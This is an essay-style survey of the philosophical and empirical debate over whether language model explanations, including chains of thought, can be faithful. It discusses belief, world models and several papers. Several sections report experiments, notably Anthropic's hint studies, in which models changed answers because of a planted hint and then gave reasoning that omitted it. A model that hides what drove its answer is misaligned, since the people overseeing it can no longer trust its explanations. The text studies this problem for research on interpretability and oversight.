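# Whether Faithfulness Can Apply to the Explanations of Language Models

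## What faithfulness means and why its use for language models is disputed

Faithfulness, in research on artificial intelligence (AI), is the match between an explanation of a system's output and the process that produced that output. Researchers use the word mostly for large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked why it gave an answer, a model will produce a fluent reason, but that reason may not reflect how it produced the answer. A large body of research investigates whether it does, and most of that research assumes that the question makes sense. Some critics disagree because they hold that only something with beliefs can explain itself faithfully or unfaithfully, and that language models have no beliefs. Some of their opponents reply that faithfulness needs only a process and a description of it, others that an explanation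 is faithful if it helps people predict the model, and others that models do have states close enough to beliefs.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model will most likely continue with "Neil Armstrong". A program picks a token according to the computed probabilities, attaches it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

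Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. The loop runs until the answer is complete.

Only the tokens carry information from one run to the next. In practice the software stores some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board before each loss. Such a person would write down whatever they needed for the next round but leave much of their thinking unwritten.

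A language model generates explanations token by token, as it does all its text, and an explanation can come before or after the answer. A post-hoc explanation starts when the answer's tokens are already in the sequence, so it cannot have helped to produce them. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer, and the model computes the answer from a sequence that includes this text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts chains of thought among a model's self-explanations, meaning texts in which a model states why it gave an answer. Many readers take them that way too, though some training methods reward only the final answer and do not constrain what the reasoning text says.

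A chain of thought has a causal role because it comes before the answer, but that does not make it a description of the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each term from the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The five earlier numbers go into the calculation, but the sequence does not show the sums, and a different procedure could have printed the same numbers.

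### An example: the hint that goes unmentioned

A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers D. The researcher then gives it the same question with a hint in the prompt, such as metadata that lists C as the correct answer, and the model answers C. Its explanation contains only reasons for C based on the content of the question and doesn't mention the metadata.

The example comes from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a summary of experiments by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In those experiments, when the Claude model of the time used a hint, it mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases. The two prompts differ only in the hint. So unless the switch from D to C came from random sampling, which repeated runs can rule out, the hint changed the answer and the explanation omits it. Anthropic compares the case to a student who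 finds a note with the answer before an exam, copies it, and then writes out reasoning as though the note had never existed.

### The standard definition

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Most later work cites this definition. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses essentially the same wording and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which may disagree with one another.

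Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before chatbots that explain themselves were in wide use, and had in mind explanations such as heat maps, which mark the input words that supposedly mattered most to a decision. They recognized that their definition left open what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found no agreed answer in the literature, but they described, without endorsing, three assumptions that researchers worked from: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and some parts of an input matter more than others, with each part contributing independently.

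They also wanted to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process. Strict faithfulness is therefore a "unicorn", and it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

The definition doesn't mention belief, but it does contain the phrase "reasoning process", and much of the dispute is about what that phrase means. It could cover any computation that leads from input to output. It could also mean weighing considerations that the reasoner takes to be true, in which case the definition implicitly requires belief. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) doesn't choose between these readings. It says the 2020 framework gives too little operational detail and proposes that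 a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

### Plausibility, truth and honesty

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In the hint example, the case for C may be excellent even though it is not why the model switched. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that people should have no part in judging faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagined a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these heat maps because they would trust the answers whose heat maps looked sensible, even though the highlighted text played no special part in any answer. The worst case, in their view, is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given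 to someone like a judge, who relies on a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the stated reasons for the prediction.

Faithfulness also differs from truth, since a faithful explanation has to be true of the model but need not be true of the world. Suppose a chain of thought says that 7×8 is 54, and the model carries the 54 through to its final answer. The arithmetic is wrong, but the explanation may still be faithful, and the benchmark *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) explicitly allows for this in its instructions to graders. Conversely, if the hint happens to be correct, every sentence in the model's argument for C could be true, and the explanation would still leave out the hint. Some texts that pass for explanations of an answer are not about the model at all. Agarwal and colleagues give a sample output in which a model attributes the blue of the sky to the scattering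 of light, which explains the sky's color but not why the model wrote that answer.

The most important contrast here is with honesty, which in the usual sense is the match between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. A person who sincerely gives the wrong reason for her own choice is honest, but her explanation is unfaithful. Anthropic does not separate the two when it calls a student who admits to using the note "honest and faithful". This does no harm in the student's case, since the student knows about the note, but the difference matters for the model. On the thin reading, its explanation is unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the text omits it. To call the explanation dishonest, one would also have to show that the model believed, or did something like believing, that the hint had played a part. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency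 of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that it is unclear whether models recognise such hints, and that nobody should expect a model to report what it has not recognised.

There is a precedent for judging what AI systems say without relying on the idea of belief. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) defined an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. They preferred truthfulness as the standard society should hold AI systems to, partly because it "doesn't rely on understanding what it means for AI systems to 'believe' something". They were unsure what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3, a leading model at the time. They also argued that honesty is hard to check in a system whose workings are opaque, and that requiring only honesty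 would give a system an incentive to believe whatever falsehoods were useful to state.

Evans and colleagues expected that ascribing beliefs to more sophisticated systems would become useful, and they thought that a truthfulness standard could include checks for honesty. They did not say that calling an AI system honest makes no sense, so it would be a stretch to count them among the critics.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, come closer to saying so, for a different reason. They reject the definition of honesty as saying what one believes. In one of their cases, a woman's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies, truly, that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. She believes everything she says but is still being dishonest. On their account, an honest act gives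 another person reason to trust the agent. Because trust is more than reliance, they argue, honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. This is a serious argument that honesty does not apply to many AI systems, but it is based on personhood and trust, whereas the argument about faithfulness is based on belief.

"Faithful" also has a second technical use, which is easily confused with the first. Researchers call a summary faithful when it conveys the source's content without adding anything. They can check this by comparing the two texts, without considering how the model produced the summary. Nobody thinks a program needs beliefs to write a faithful summary, but this does not show that it can give a faithful explanation without them, because an explanation has to match a process rather than a text.

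### Belief, world model, expectation and belief comparison

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of regarding something as true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that a person who believes something is typically disposed to act as if it were true. On these two accounts together, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does. Many writers use the more cautious term "belief-like state" for an internal state of a model that plays some or all of these roles, whether or not it is properly called a belief.

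A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to make predictions. An expectation is a prediction that a system holds and that later events can confirm or contradict. Belief comparison means checking what one believed or expected against what one now finds or says, and registering a mismatch. When a man reaches for the light switch in a hotel room and touches bare wall, he notices that his picture of the room led him to expect a switch in the wrong place. He can do something similar with his own words, as when he hears himself give a reason for a decision and realises that it was not the real one.

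Shanahan ties belief closely to this ability, arguing that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A language model makes predictions of one kind, since it assigns probabilities to next tokens, but this doesn't settle whether it has expectations about anything besides text.

### "Always unfaithful" and "neither faithful nor unfaithful"

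People who distrust what models say about themselves tend to make one of two claims, and often switch between them. One is that the explanations are always unfaithful. Levy and colleagues come close to this when they state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) makes a weaker version of the claim in its title. Both versions are factual claims that the text failed to describe a process it could have described. Evidence can directly support or undermine them, and a single faithful explanation would refute the universal one.

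The other claim is that the term does not apply at all, so a model's explanation is neither faithful nor unfaithful. On this view, calling an explanation either one is a category mistake, the error of applying a term to a kind of thing of which it can be neither true nor false. A stock example is "The number two is green", which seems wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* notes that "The number two isn't green" is just as odd. One explanation is that both sentences presuppose that the number has a colour. Presuppositions generally survive negation. For example, "George stopped smoking" and "George didn't stop smoking" both presuppose that he used to smoke.

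Suppose that "faithful" presupposes an explainer with beliefs, and that language models have none. Then calling a model's explanation "unfaithful" is as defective as calling it "faithful". Anyone who takes this view has to give up the blanket verdict of Levy and colleagues and the usual description of the hint experiments. Both sides can still accept the finding that the hint changed the answer and the text did not mention it. On the graded scale that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, "always unfaithful" puts every model explanation at or near zero, whereas the claim that the term does not apply means that model explanations have no place on the scale. Findings of unfaithfulness, however many there are, therefore cannot show that the term fails to apply, because each one assumes that it applies.

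Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes, which complicates the accusation. Some think that sentences containing them are meaningless, some that they have meaning but no truth value, and some that they are trivially false. If the last view is right, "not faithful" is trivially true of everything a model says about itself, and calling an explanation unfaithful seems to amount to saying that faithfulness cannot apply to it. The two claims still differ, because a finding of unfaithfulness is supposed to be informative about a particular explanation, and a trivial truth about all of them would not be.

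A failed presupposition is not always a category mistake. "The king of France is bald" fails only because France happens to have no king. If models merely happen to lack beliefs, the objection to calling their explanations faithful is of this milder kind, and it might not apply to the next model. Shanahan makes a similar distinction. He writes that it is "a profound category mistake" to confuse knowing which words are likely to follow with knowing a fact, but he is referring to the bare model, which only predicts sequences. He considers the idea that the whole dialogue system built around it has beliefs to be meaningful, but false for the simple question-answering systems he was discussing in 2022.

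The claim that models lack beliefs is disputed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds and finds neither conclusive. The view that a model's explanations are neither faithful nor unfaithful depends on two premises, that faithfulness requires beliefs and that models have none. One can accept either premise and reject the other.

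## The case that only something with beliefs can be faithful

A driver leaves the motorway early and explains that there was a jam ahead. Her explanation is faithful if she thought there was a jam and turned off for that reason, even if the road was in fact clear. What the explanation has to match, on this way of thinking, is something she took to be true. The argument that faithfulness requires belief starts from cases like hers and extends to language models:

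1. To explain oneself faithfully is to say what one actually took to be so and acted on. To explain oneself unfaithfully is to say something else instead.
2. Only something with beliefs can take a thing to be so and act on it.
3. Beliefs require a world model, expectations, and the ability to compare them with what turns up.
4. Language models lack these.
5. So the explanations of language models are neither faithful nor unfaithful.

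The argument has no canonical text. It combines claims from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else.

The argument needs the second half of premise 1, which is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument shows only that no model explanation is faithful, which people who call all such explanations unfaithful already think. Showing that they can't be unfaithful either requires treating an unfaithful explanation as one that misreports what the explainer believed, which is impossible for something without beliefs. The premise still leaves faithfulness distinct from honesty, since a sincere speaker can be wrong about what moved her.

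### Why explaining oneself seems to require beliefs

Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are considerations that the agent took to count in favour of it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. It isn't, so she has no such normative reason, but the iron is still her motivating reason, and it can motivate her only because she believes spinach is a good source of it. An explanation that left out the iron would not be faithful to how she decided to eat the spinach.

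Many accounts of action therefore include belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson analysed a "primary reason" as a belief paired with a desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. Freitag (2024) reaches a similar view in *Reasons and 'because'*, where he distinguishes what he thinks are two uses of "because". In "the road is wet because it rained", the word operates on the supposed fact that it rained. When the driver says that she turned off because there was a jam, she is giving her reason, and "because" operates on her belief that there was a jam. This would explain why her sentence can be a good explanation of what she did even though the road was clear.

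In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) draws on this tradition to examine explainable AI (XAI), a collection of techniques for explaining the outputs of "black-box" models, whose inner workings are too complicated for people to follow. People talking informally about XAI often suggest that these techniques show a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff sorts theories of reason explanation into two families, one causal or dispositional and the other interpretative, and argues that neither can be applied to XAI.

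On causal and dispositional theories, an agent's reasons are states that cause the action or dispose the agent to perform it. A black-box model has internal states that cause its outputs. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the agent takes something to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could ground such an attitude. For example, a model that scores loan applications might have a state that lowers the score for certain postcodes. That state explains the low score, but it does not follow that the model regards the postcode as a reason for a low score, or has any attitude towards the postcode.

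Interpretative theories put less weight on inner causes. They hold that a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. *Reason explanation* (2004) similarly treats such explanations as responses to why-questions. Graff holds that whoever offers one must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker. For the loan model, one such question is why the postcode should matter at all. An interpreter must also assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. In Graff's view, neither black-box models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions.

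Graff's argument is about XAI methods, but unlike most of these, such as heat maps, a language model can answer follow-up questions. After justifying a low score, it will readily say why postcodes matter, and its answer may be sensible. But Graff requires accuracy, and an answer can accurately describe the model's perspective only if the model has concerns and beliefs. So Graff's interpretative condition supports the link between reasons and beliefs in premise 2, but leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

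Graff recommends treating XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, partly because talk of a model's reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the model too much. This doesn't imply that faithfulness fails to apply either, since a causal explanation can also be right or wrong about what happened inside the model. Someone could accept Graff's whole case and still call a correct causal explanation faithful, unless premise 1 is right to reserve the word for explanations that cite reasons. I don't see an argument for that restriction in the philosophy of action alone, which is about what reasons are and has little bearing on what AI researchers should mean by "faithful".

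### Reasons without awareness

Baum and colleagues defend the view that Graff attacks. They accept that an explanation should cite motivating reasons, but they propose a "functional picture" on which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. A consideration can then count in favour of an output "in the agent's eyes" without the agent being aware of anything. Likewise, a system that is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain premises has the functional profile of a reasoner, and they are willing to call what it does reasoning.

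Baum and colleagues imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who wants a Black woman called April among the top three candidates for a job, while a software system recommends leaving her out. The system may be biased against women of colour, or it may have detected that applicants with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for it. If he knew what information the system had relied on, he could compare the reasons for its recommendation with his own.

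For this to work, the explanation has to cite the information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Baum and colleagues say so, and they rule out confabulations. They are in effect requiring faithfulness, though not by that name, from a system to which they attribute no awareness. If that requirement makes sense, premise 2 is false, or at least "belief" in premise 2 has to be meant in a very weak sense.

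But Graff's objection to causal theories applies here. A thermostat's reading of 16 degrees determines whether the heating comes on, so a loose enough functional account would count the reading as the thermostat's reason. Most people would hesitate to say that the reading favours anything from the thermostat's point of view. Baum and colleagues also have difficulty with systems that may have no decision process in the relevant sense. They suggest that people could still explain such systems well enough from outside, by methodically interpreting their behaviour. Such an explanation may be useful to Herbert, but it cannot be faithful to a reasoning process if the system has none.

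Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, is less concerned about this gap. He grants that XAI techniques often give interpretable explanations that have no basis in a faithful account of how the network computes its predictions, and he argues that this is broadly the right approach. People also state their reasons in the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires, even for official and high-stakes decisions. Zerilli thinks an explanation in that vocabulary that tracks the system's behaviour will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, although some cases call for something deeper. He defends talk of a model's reasons by lowering the demand for faithfulness, so his argument offers less support than it first appears to for calling a model's explanations faithful.

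*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the inference that, because human decisions are opaque too, simplified explanations that cite reasons should be good enough for algorithms. Its title identifies the difference as a lack of regulative reasons in AI. Other work goes further in the direction of Baum and colleagues. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain outputs by a system's own practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends viewing some AI systems as intentional agents, and points out that this view yields the contrastive explanations people usually want, of why a system did one thing rather than another.

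### The coin in the pocket

The best-known support for Premise 3, which says what it takes to have a belief, comes from Davidson's essay on animal minds. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. He is surprised, but he would not have been if he had held no belief about a coin. The blog Notes from the Wired gives this example in its summary of the essay and adds that surprise involves an awareness of the contrast between what one believed and what happened.

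Davidson argues that to be aware of the contrast, the man has to recognise that what he believed a moment ago was false. That is a belief about a belief, so the man needs the concept of belief. Davidson also holds that only something capable of surprise can have beliefs. It follows that nothing can have beliefs, or other attitudes to a proposition such as hope or fear, without the concept of belief. He then argues that this concept requires language, which is why he denies that animals without language have beliefs.

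The coin example shows that surprise requires belief. It does not show that belief requires the capacity for surprise, which premise 3 depends on. The reasoning for that step is that beliefs can be mistaken, and it makes little sense to credit a creature with beliefs if it could never recognise a mistake. Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp, so male wasps try to mate with it. A man fooled by a similar plant would have a mistaken belief, but according to the notes, the wasp "just does what it does" and has no belief.

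Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that Davidson's argument relies on an ambiguity in "concept of belief". In a demanding sense, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to others, which many psychologists think children can do from about age four. But two- and three-year-olds tell people what they think and want, and nobody seriously doubts that they have beliefs. So belief doesn't require the concept in this sense. Some newer studies suggest that even infants understand false belief. If those studies are right, the concept doesn't require language, and Davidson's argument fails at a different step.

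In an undemanding sense, having the concept means only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks Davidson probably meant this, since he treats surprise as the mark of having the concept. But having the concept in this sense doesn't require language. In experiments by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched one toy and then another disappear behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes the longer look as surprise at a failed expectation, in children still many months from speaking. Researchers have used the same method with other primates. She notes that work by Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, questioned the interpretation of some of this evidence.

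In an intermediate sense, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Roskies finds no clear argument that a believer must be able to do this. People have many beliefs without having beliefs about them, and it seems that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its own beliefs. Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid.

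Roskies's objection mainly weakens the link between belief and language. It doesn't challenge the more modest idea that a believer can notice when what it finds differs from what it expected, and give more weight to what it finds. The infants she discusses can do this. Premise 3 can therefore be kept in a form that requires neither speech nor reflection on one's own mind, but that form has little positive support. Roskies argues only that infants and monkeys have what is required if belief requires the capacity for surprise, not that belief does require it.

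A critic of model explanations could drop the demand for self-reflection as a condition on having beliefs but might reasonably keep it as a condition on explaining oneself. An infant who expects two toys cannot explain why she is staring. To do so, she would have to pick out which of her expectations was responsible, and that takes something like the intermediate concept of belief. For language models, the question would be whether they have any access to the states that produced their answers.

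Relying on Donald Davidson to deny that language models have beliefs is risky because, according to Roskies, he thought language both necessary and sufficient for having them. A critic who does so has to say that models produce sentences without having language in his sense, which includes expressing one's thoughts and understanding what others say and think. Davidson also held that a creature has beliefs because it can be interpreted as a rational believer, and language models are at least easier to interpret this way than wasps. In *Rational Animals*, he assumed that something prevents computers from being rational, but he left open whether it is only the way they come into being.

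*Active Inference* (2026), a more recent attempt to connect world models with explanation, has a similar limitation. It defines agency as the capacity for intentional, rational and explainable actions, and holds that a world model guarantees explainability by connecting an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions to what it does. That would make a world model sufficient for this kind of explainability, but Premise 3 is that a world model is necessary for having beliefs.

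### What Bob can do and BOT cannot

Shanahan makes the most careful case for premise 4. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob replies that he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural for her to remark that Bob and BOT both knew.

Bob has abilities that people take for granted in one another. He can look the matter up, ask someone who knows, think it over or argue about it, all of which rely on standards outside himself by which his answer can be wrong. He also understands that Alice is a person and that his reply will affect what she believes. BOT can do none of this. Its language model computes which words are likely to follow the question, and the surrounding software does little more than manage turn-taking. Alice's remark is harmless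 as a figure of speech, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Shanahan, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it were a rational agent to make sense of its behaviour.

Shanahan considers the reply that a model might have developed mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, simply because they help it predict text. He accepts that training can produce surprising mechanisms and that a model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he maintains that the bare model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has nothing to check its words against. This part of his argument is the most open to objection, because training on text might produce a state that tracks truth fairly well without any direct contact with the world.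 Researchers have since used probes to look for such states.

Shanahan's conclusion about the bare model does not automatically extend to a larger system built around it. He considers several ways of extending BOT. If the system regularly consulted a trustworthy website and corrected its predictions accordingly, he would find it more tempting to credit it with beliefs, although he stresses that it would still be very different from Alice. A system that describes images may call something a dog because of a kennel in the background, so its words may not be reliably connected to the dog. If it checked its statements against the image and learned from its errors, talk of belief would be less problematic. He is just as cautious about SayCan, a robot whose language model suggests actions while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which are feasible.

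Shanahan's argument depends on what a given system can do, and he explicitly leaves open whether some system based on a language model could warrant talk of beliefs. He was writing in 2022 and 2023. Many assistants now search the web, run programs and respond to the results, so BOT is no longer a good example of the systems whose explanations people study. Premise 4 is therefore harder to defend for an assistant with tools than for a bare model, and anyone defending it has to specify which of the two produces the explanation.

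Two other parts of Shanahan's paper do not fit easily with the argument. He thinks that whether language models reason is harder to settle than whether they have beliefs, because logic works the same way whatever its premises are about. From "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle" it follows that Gilfred is splonky, and we can see this without any beliefs about squirgles. If a system could reason without beliefs, then an account of its reasoning could presumably be accurate or inaccurate without them too. Shanahan also applies the word "faithful" to theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions by the rules of logic. Their output is faithful to logic because the causal structure of the computation mirrors the structure of the inference. Faithfulness to logic is different from the faithfulness of an explanation, but it is still a comparison between sentences and a process,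 and belief plays no part in it.

### Whether events can surprise a language model

Richard Sutton, a 2024 Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, gives a different argument for premise 4. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he denied that language models have world models, which would let them predict what will happen. He said they can predict what a person would say, which amounts to mimicking beings who have a model of the world.

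Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, and it will answer. Sutton agreed but said that the model would still have no prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing that happened next would surprise it, and it would not change if the user said something else. Patel pointed out that models working on mathematics problems sometimes write that their approach is wrong and start again. He also suggested that predicting the next token, and adjusting when the guess is wrong, is what Sutton was asking for. Sutton replied that a model's next token is its own action, not a prediction of how the world will respond. He thought training taught models from a kind of data that they would never encounter in normal life.

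Sutton does not separate two claims. One is that a language model has no expectations about what will happen that events could contradict. The other is that an unexpected event does not lead the model to learn. The second claim sounds most plausible if learning means a lasting change to the model, since an ordinary conversation does not change the trained parameters. But lasting change is too strict a test for belief. A man with severe amnesia may reach for his coin, be startled to find it gone, and forget the episode ten minutes later. He still had a belief about the coin and registered that it was false. Davidson's example requires a response to the mismatch at the time, and Patel's example of a model changing its approach is at least a candidate for that.

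Sutton also made an exception for mathematics, where he accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought working out the consequences of assumptions was very different from learning how the physical world behaves. Many of the chains of thought that researchers check for faithfulness are about mathematics or logic, so his objection may not cover them. His central claim is in any case empirical, and experimenters can test it by giving models events that contradict what came before.

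### Commitments in place of beliefs

One version of the argument makes no claims about inner states. Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Other people can then hold the speaker to it, infer what follows from it and ask her to justify it. If it conflicts with something else she has said or has to accept, she may lose her entitlement to it and have to withdraw or revise it. Giving a reason is part of this practice. Someone who says that an app only helps with loneliness may, given her other claims, be committed to playing down its risks, whether or not she has noticed.

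Muhammad tests a language model against this standard in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In November 2025, Muhammad asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should be free to choose, that such companions can bring "genuine comfort" to isolated people, and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using more loaded terms such as "commodification of intimacy". The model took the new concerns seriously but kept its conclusion, arguing that social media and dating apps are regulated rather than banned.

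In a third prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model acknowledged a conflict with its earlier answer and said that prohibition would become more defensible. But it described only what would follow if the data showed such harm, and never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its position but did not revise it, and that the explanations of current models are tools for people who exchange reasons, but not yet clearly moves by a participant in that exchange.

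This is one conversation with three prompts, and a more charitable reading is possible. The studies were hypothetical, so a careful person might also have answered conditionally and waited for evidence before withdrawing anything. Muhammad replies that this caution let the model describe what would defeat its claim without ever accepting the defeat. He grants that his standard is strict, that much human conversation would fail it, and that the model's answers would count as reasons on looser accounts.

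Brandom's approach changes premise 2, so that giving reasons requires commitments one can withdraw, and it replaces the world model in premise 3 with answerability to other speakers. Anyone can check for answerability in conversation, but it is less suited to judging faithfulness. A barrister can state reasons, defend them under questioning and withdraw them when they fail, even if they played no part in how she reached her view. She would be fully answerable for what she says, but the reasons would still be an unfaithful explanation of her view. Brandom's standard may show whether a model is giving reasons at all, but passing it would not show that those reasons produced the answer.

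### The argument applied to chain-of-thought studies

In the blog post *Entry #2*, the software developer Gerard Sans applies the argument to the Anthropic study of unmentioned hints. His post is useful as an example of how people make the claim rather than as evidence for it. He praises the design of the experiments but objects that using the word "faithfulness" imposes a human framework on statistical output. He writes that language models generally lack coherent world models and stable beliefs, yet the study treats the model as an agent with stable internal states that its chain of thought ought to represent.

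The post offers no evidence for premise 4, the disputed claim about world models and beliefs. Sans also uses the vocabulary he rejects. He credits the study with showing that chains of thought are unreliable as faithful representations of what influenced an answer, and he asks how a model's internal states differ when its chain of thought is faithful and when it is unfaithful. Neither the finding nor the question makes sense if the term doesn't apply. He has a better point when he says that calling one chain of thought unfaithful does little to predict how the model will behave in other contexts. But researchers can avoid generalising from single cases and still use the word.

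### Which premise each rival denies

Some people deny premise 1 because they think an explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, whether or not the explainer believes anything. Others deny it because they define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations should cite motivating reasons but deny premise 2, since they think a system can have such reasons without awareness or belief in the ordinary sense.

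Philosophers and researchers who hold that language models have beliefs, or states close enough to them, deny premise 4. Some of them also reject premise 3, because they think belief requires less than Davidson supposed. Some critics distrust model explanations without relying on any of these premises. They question whether the text in which a model seems to explain itself is a report on its own workings, and that question would remain even if the model had beliefs.

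## The case that a model's explanation is not a report of its own workings

Other sceptics set aside the question of belief and look at the text and how a model produces and uses it. A model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by predicting tokens, and these sceptics argue that nothing in this procedure makes the explanation describe the computation behind the answer. If they are right, a model could have beliefs and still give explanations unrelated to them.

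### Explanations as further outputs

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, gets the answer "Paris" and asks for an explanation. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that the model responds by running again. It predicts likely tokens, as it did when it wrote "Paris", and does not examine how it arrived at that word. In his view, a true explanation would refer to the training data, the model's parameters or its activations, which are the values it computes as it processes an input. If the model has no access to this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but the explanation is still not based on how the model produced it.

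Sarkar calls explanations that do have such a basis "mechanismal". His examples include LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. He coins the word "exoplanations" for what models write about themselves, because these texts are exogenous to (come from outside) the outputs they seem to explain. He thinks even the term "post-hoc rationalisation" suggests too much reflection. In his view, a model that justifies its answer is producing text that resembles a typical justification.

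Sarkar worries that people will trust a model's explanations too much, and cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real. The episode shows the danger of trusting confident text, but it isn't really an example of failed self-explanation, because the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, not how ChatGPT had produced the citations. Sarkar would like systems to respond to requests for an explanation by stating that they can't explain their own behaviour, and then offering arguments for and against their answers.

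The weak step in Sarkar's argument is the claim about access, which he states as a condition but does not establish. As Levy and colleagues note, when the model writes its explanation, it either processes the earlier tokens again, which recreates exactly the same internal states, or retrieves stored copies of those states. It could therefore in principle draw on the states that led to "Paris". Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees this, and whether it happens is an empirical question.

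Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take up his argument but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. They call self-explanations "questionably faithful" and add that asking for an explanation can itself change the model's decision. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, many of which alter the input and check whether the answer changes. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer when a comma is removed, so a failed test may show only that the model is erratic. They recommend that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so they still think that explanations can be faithful or unfaithful. Some evidence also suggests that self-explanations have some connection to the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*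 found that the self-explanations of every model it examined helped other models predict what that model would do.

### Intermediate tokens without meaning

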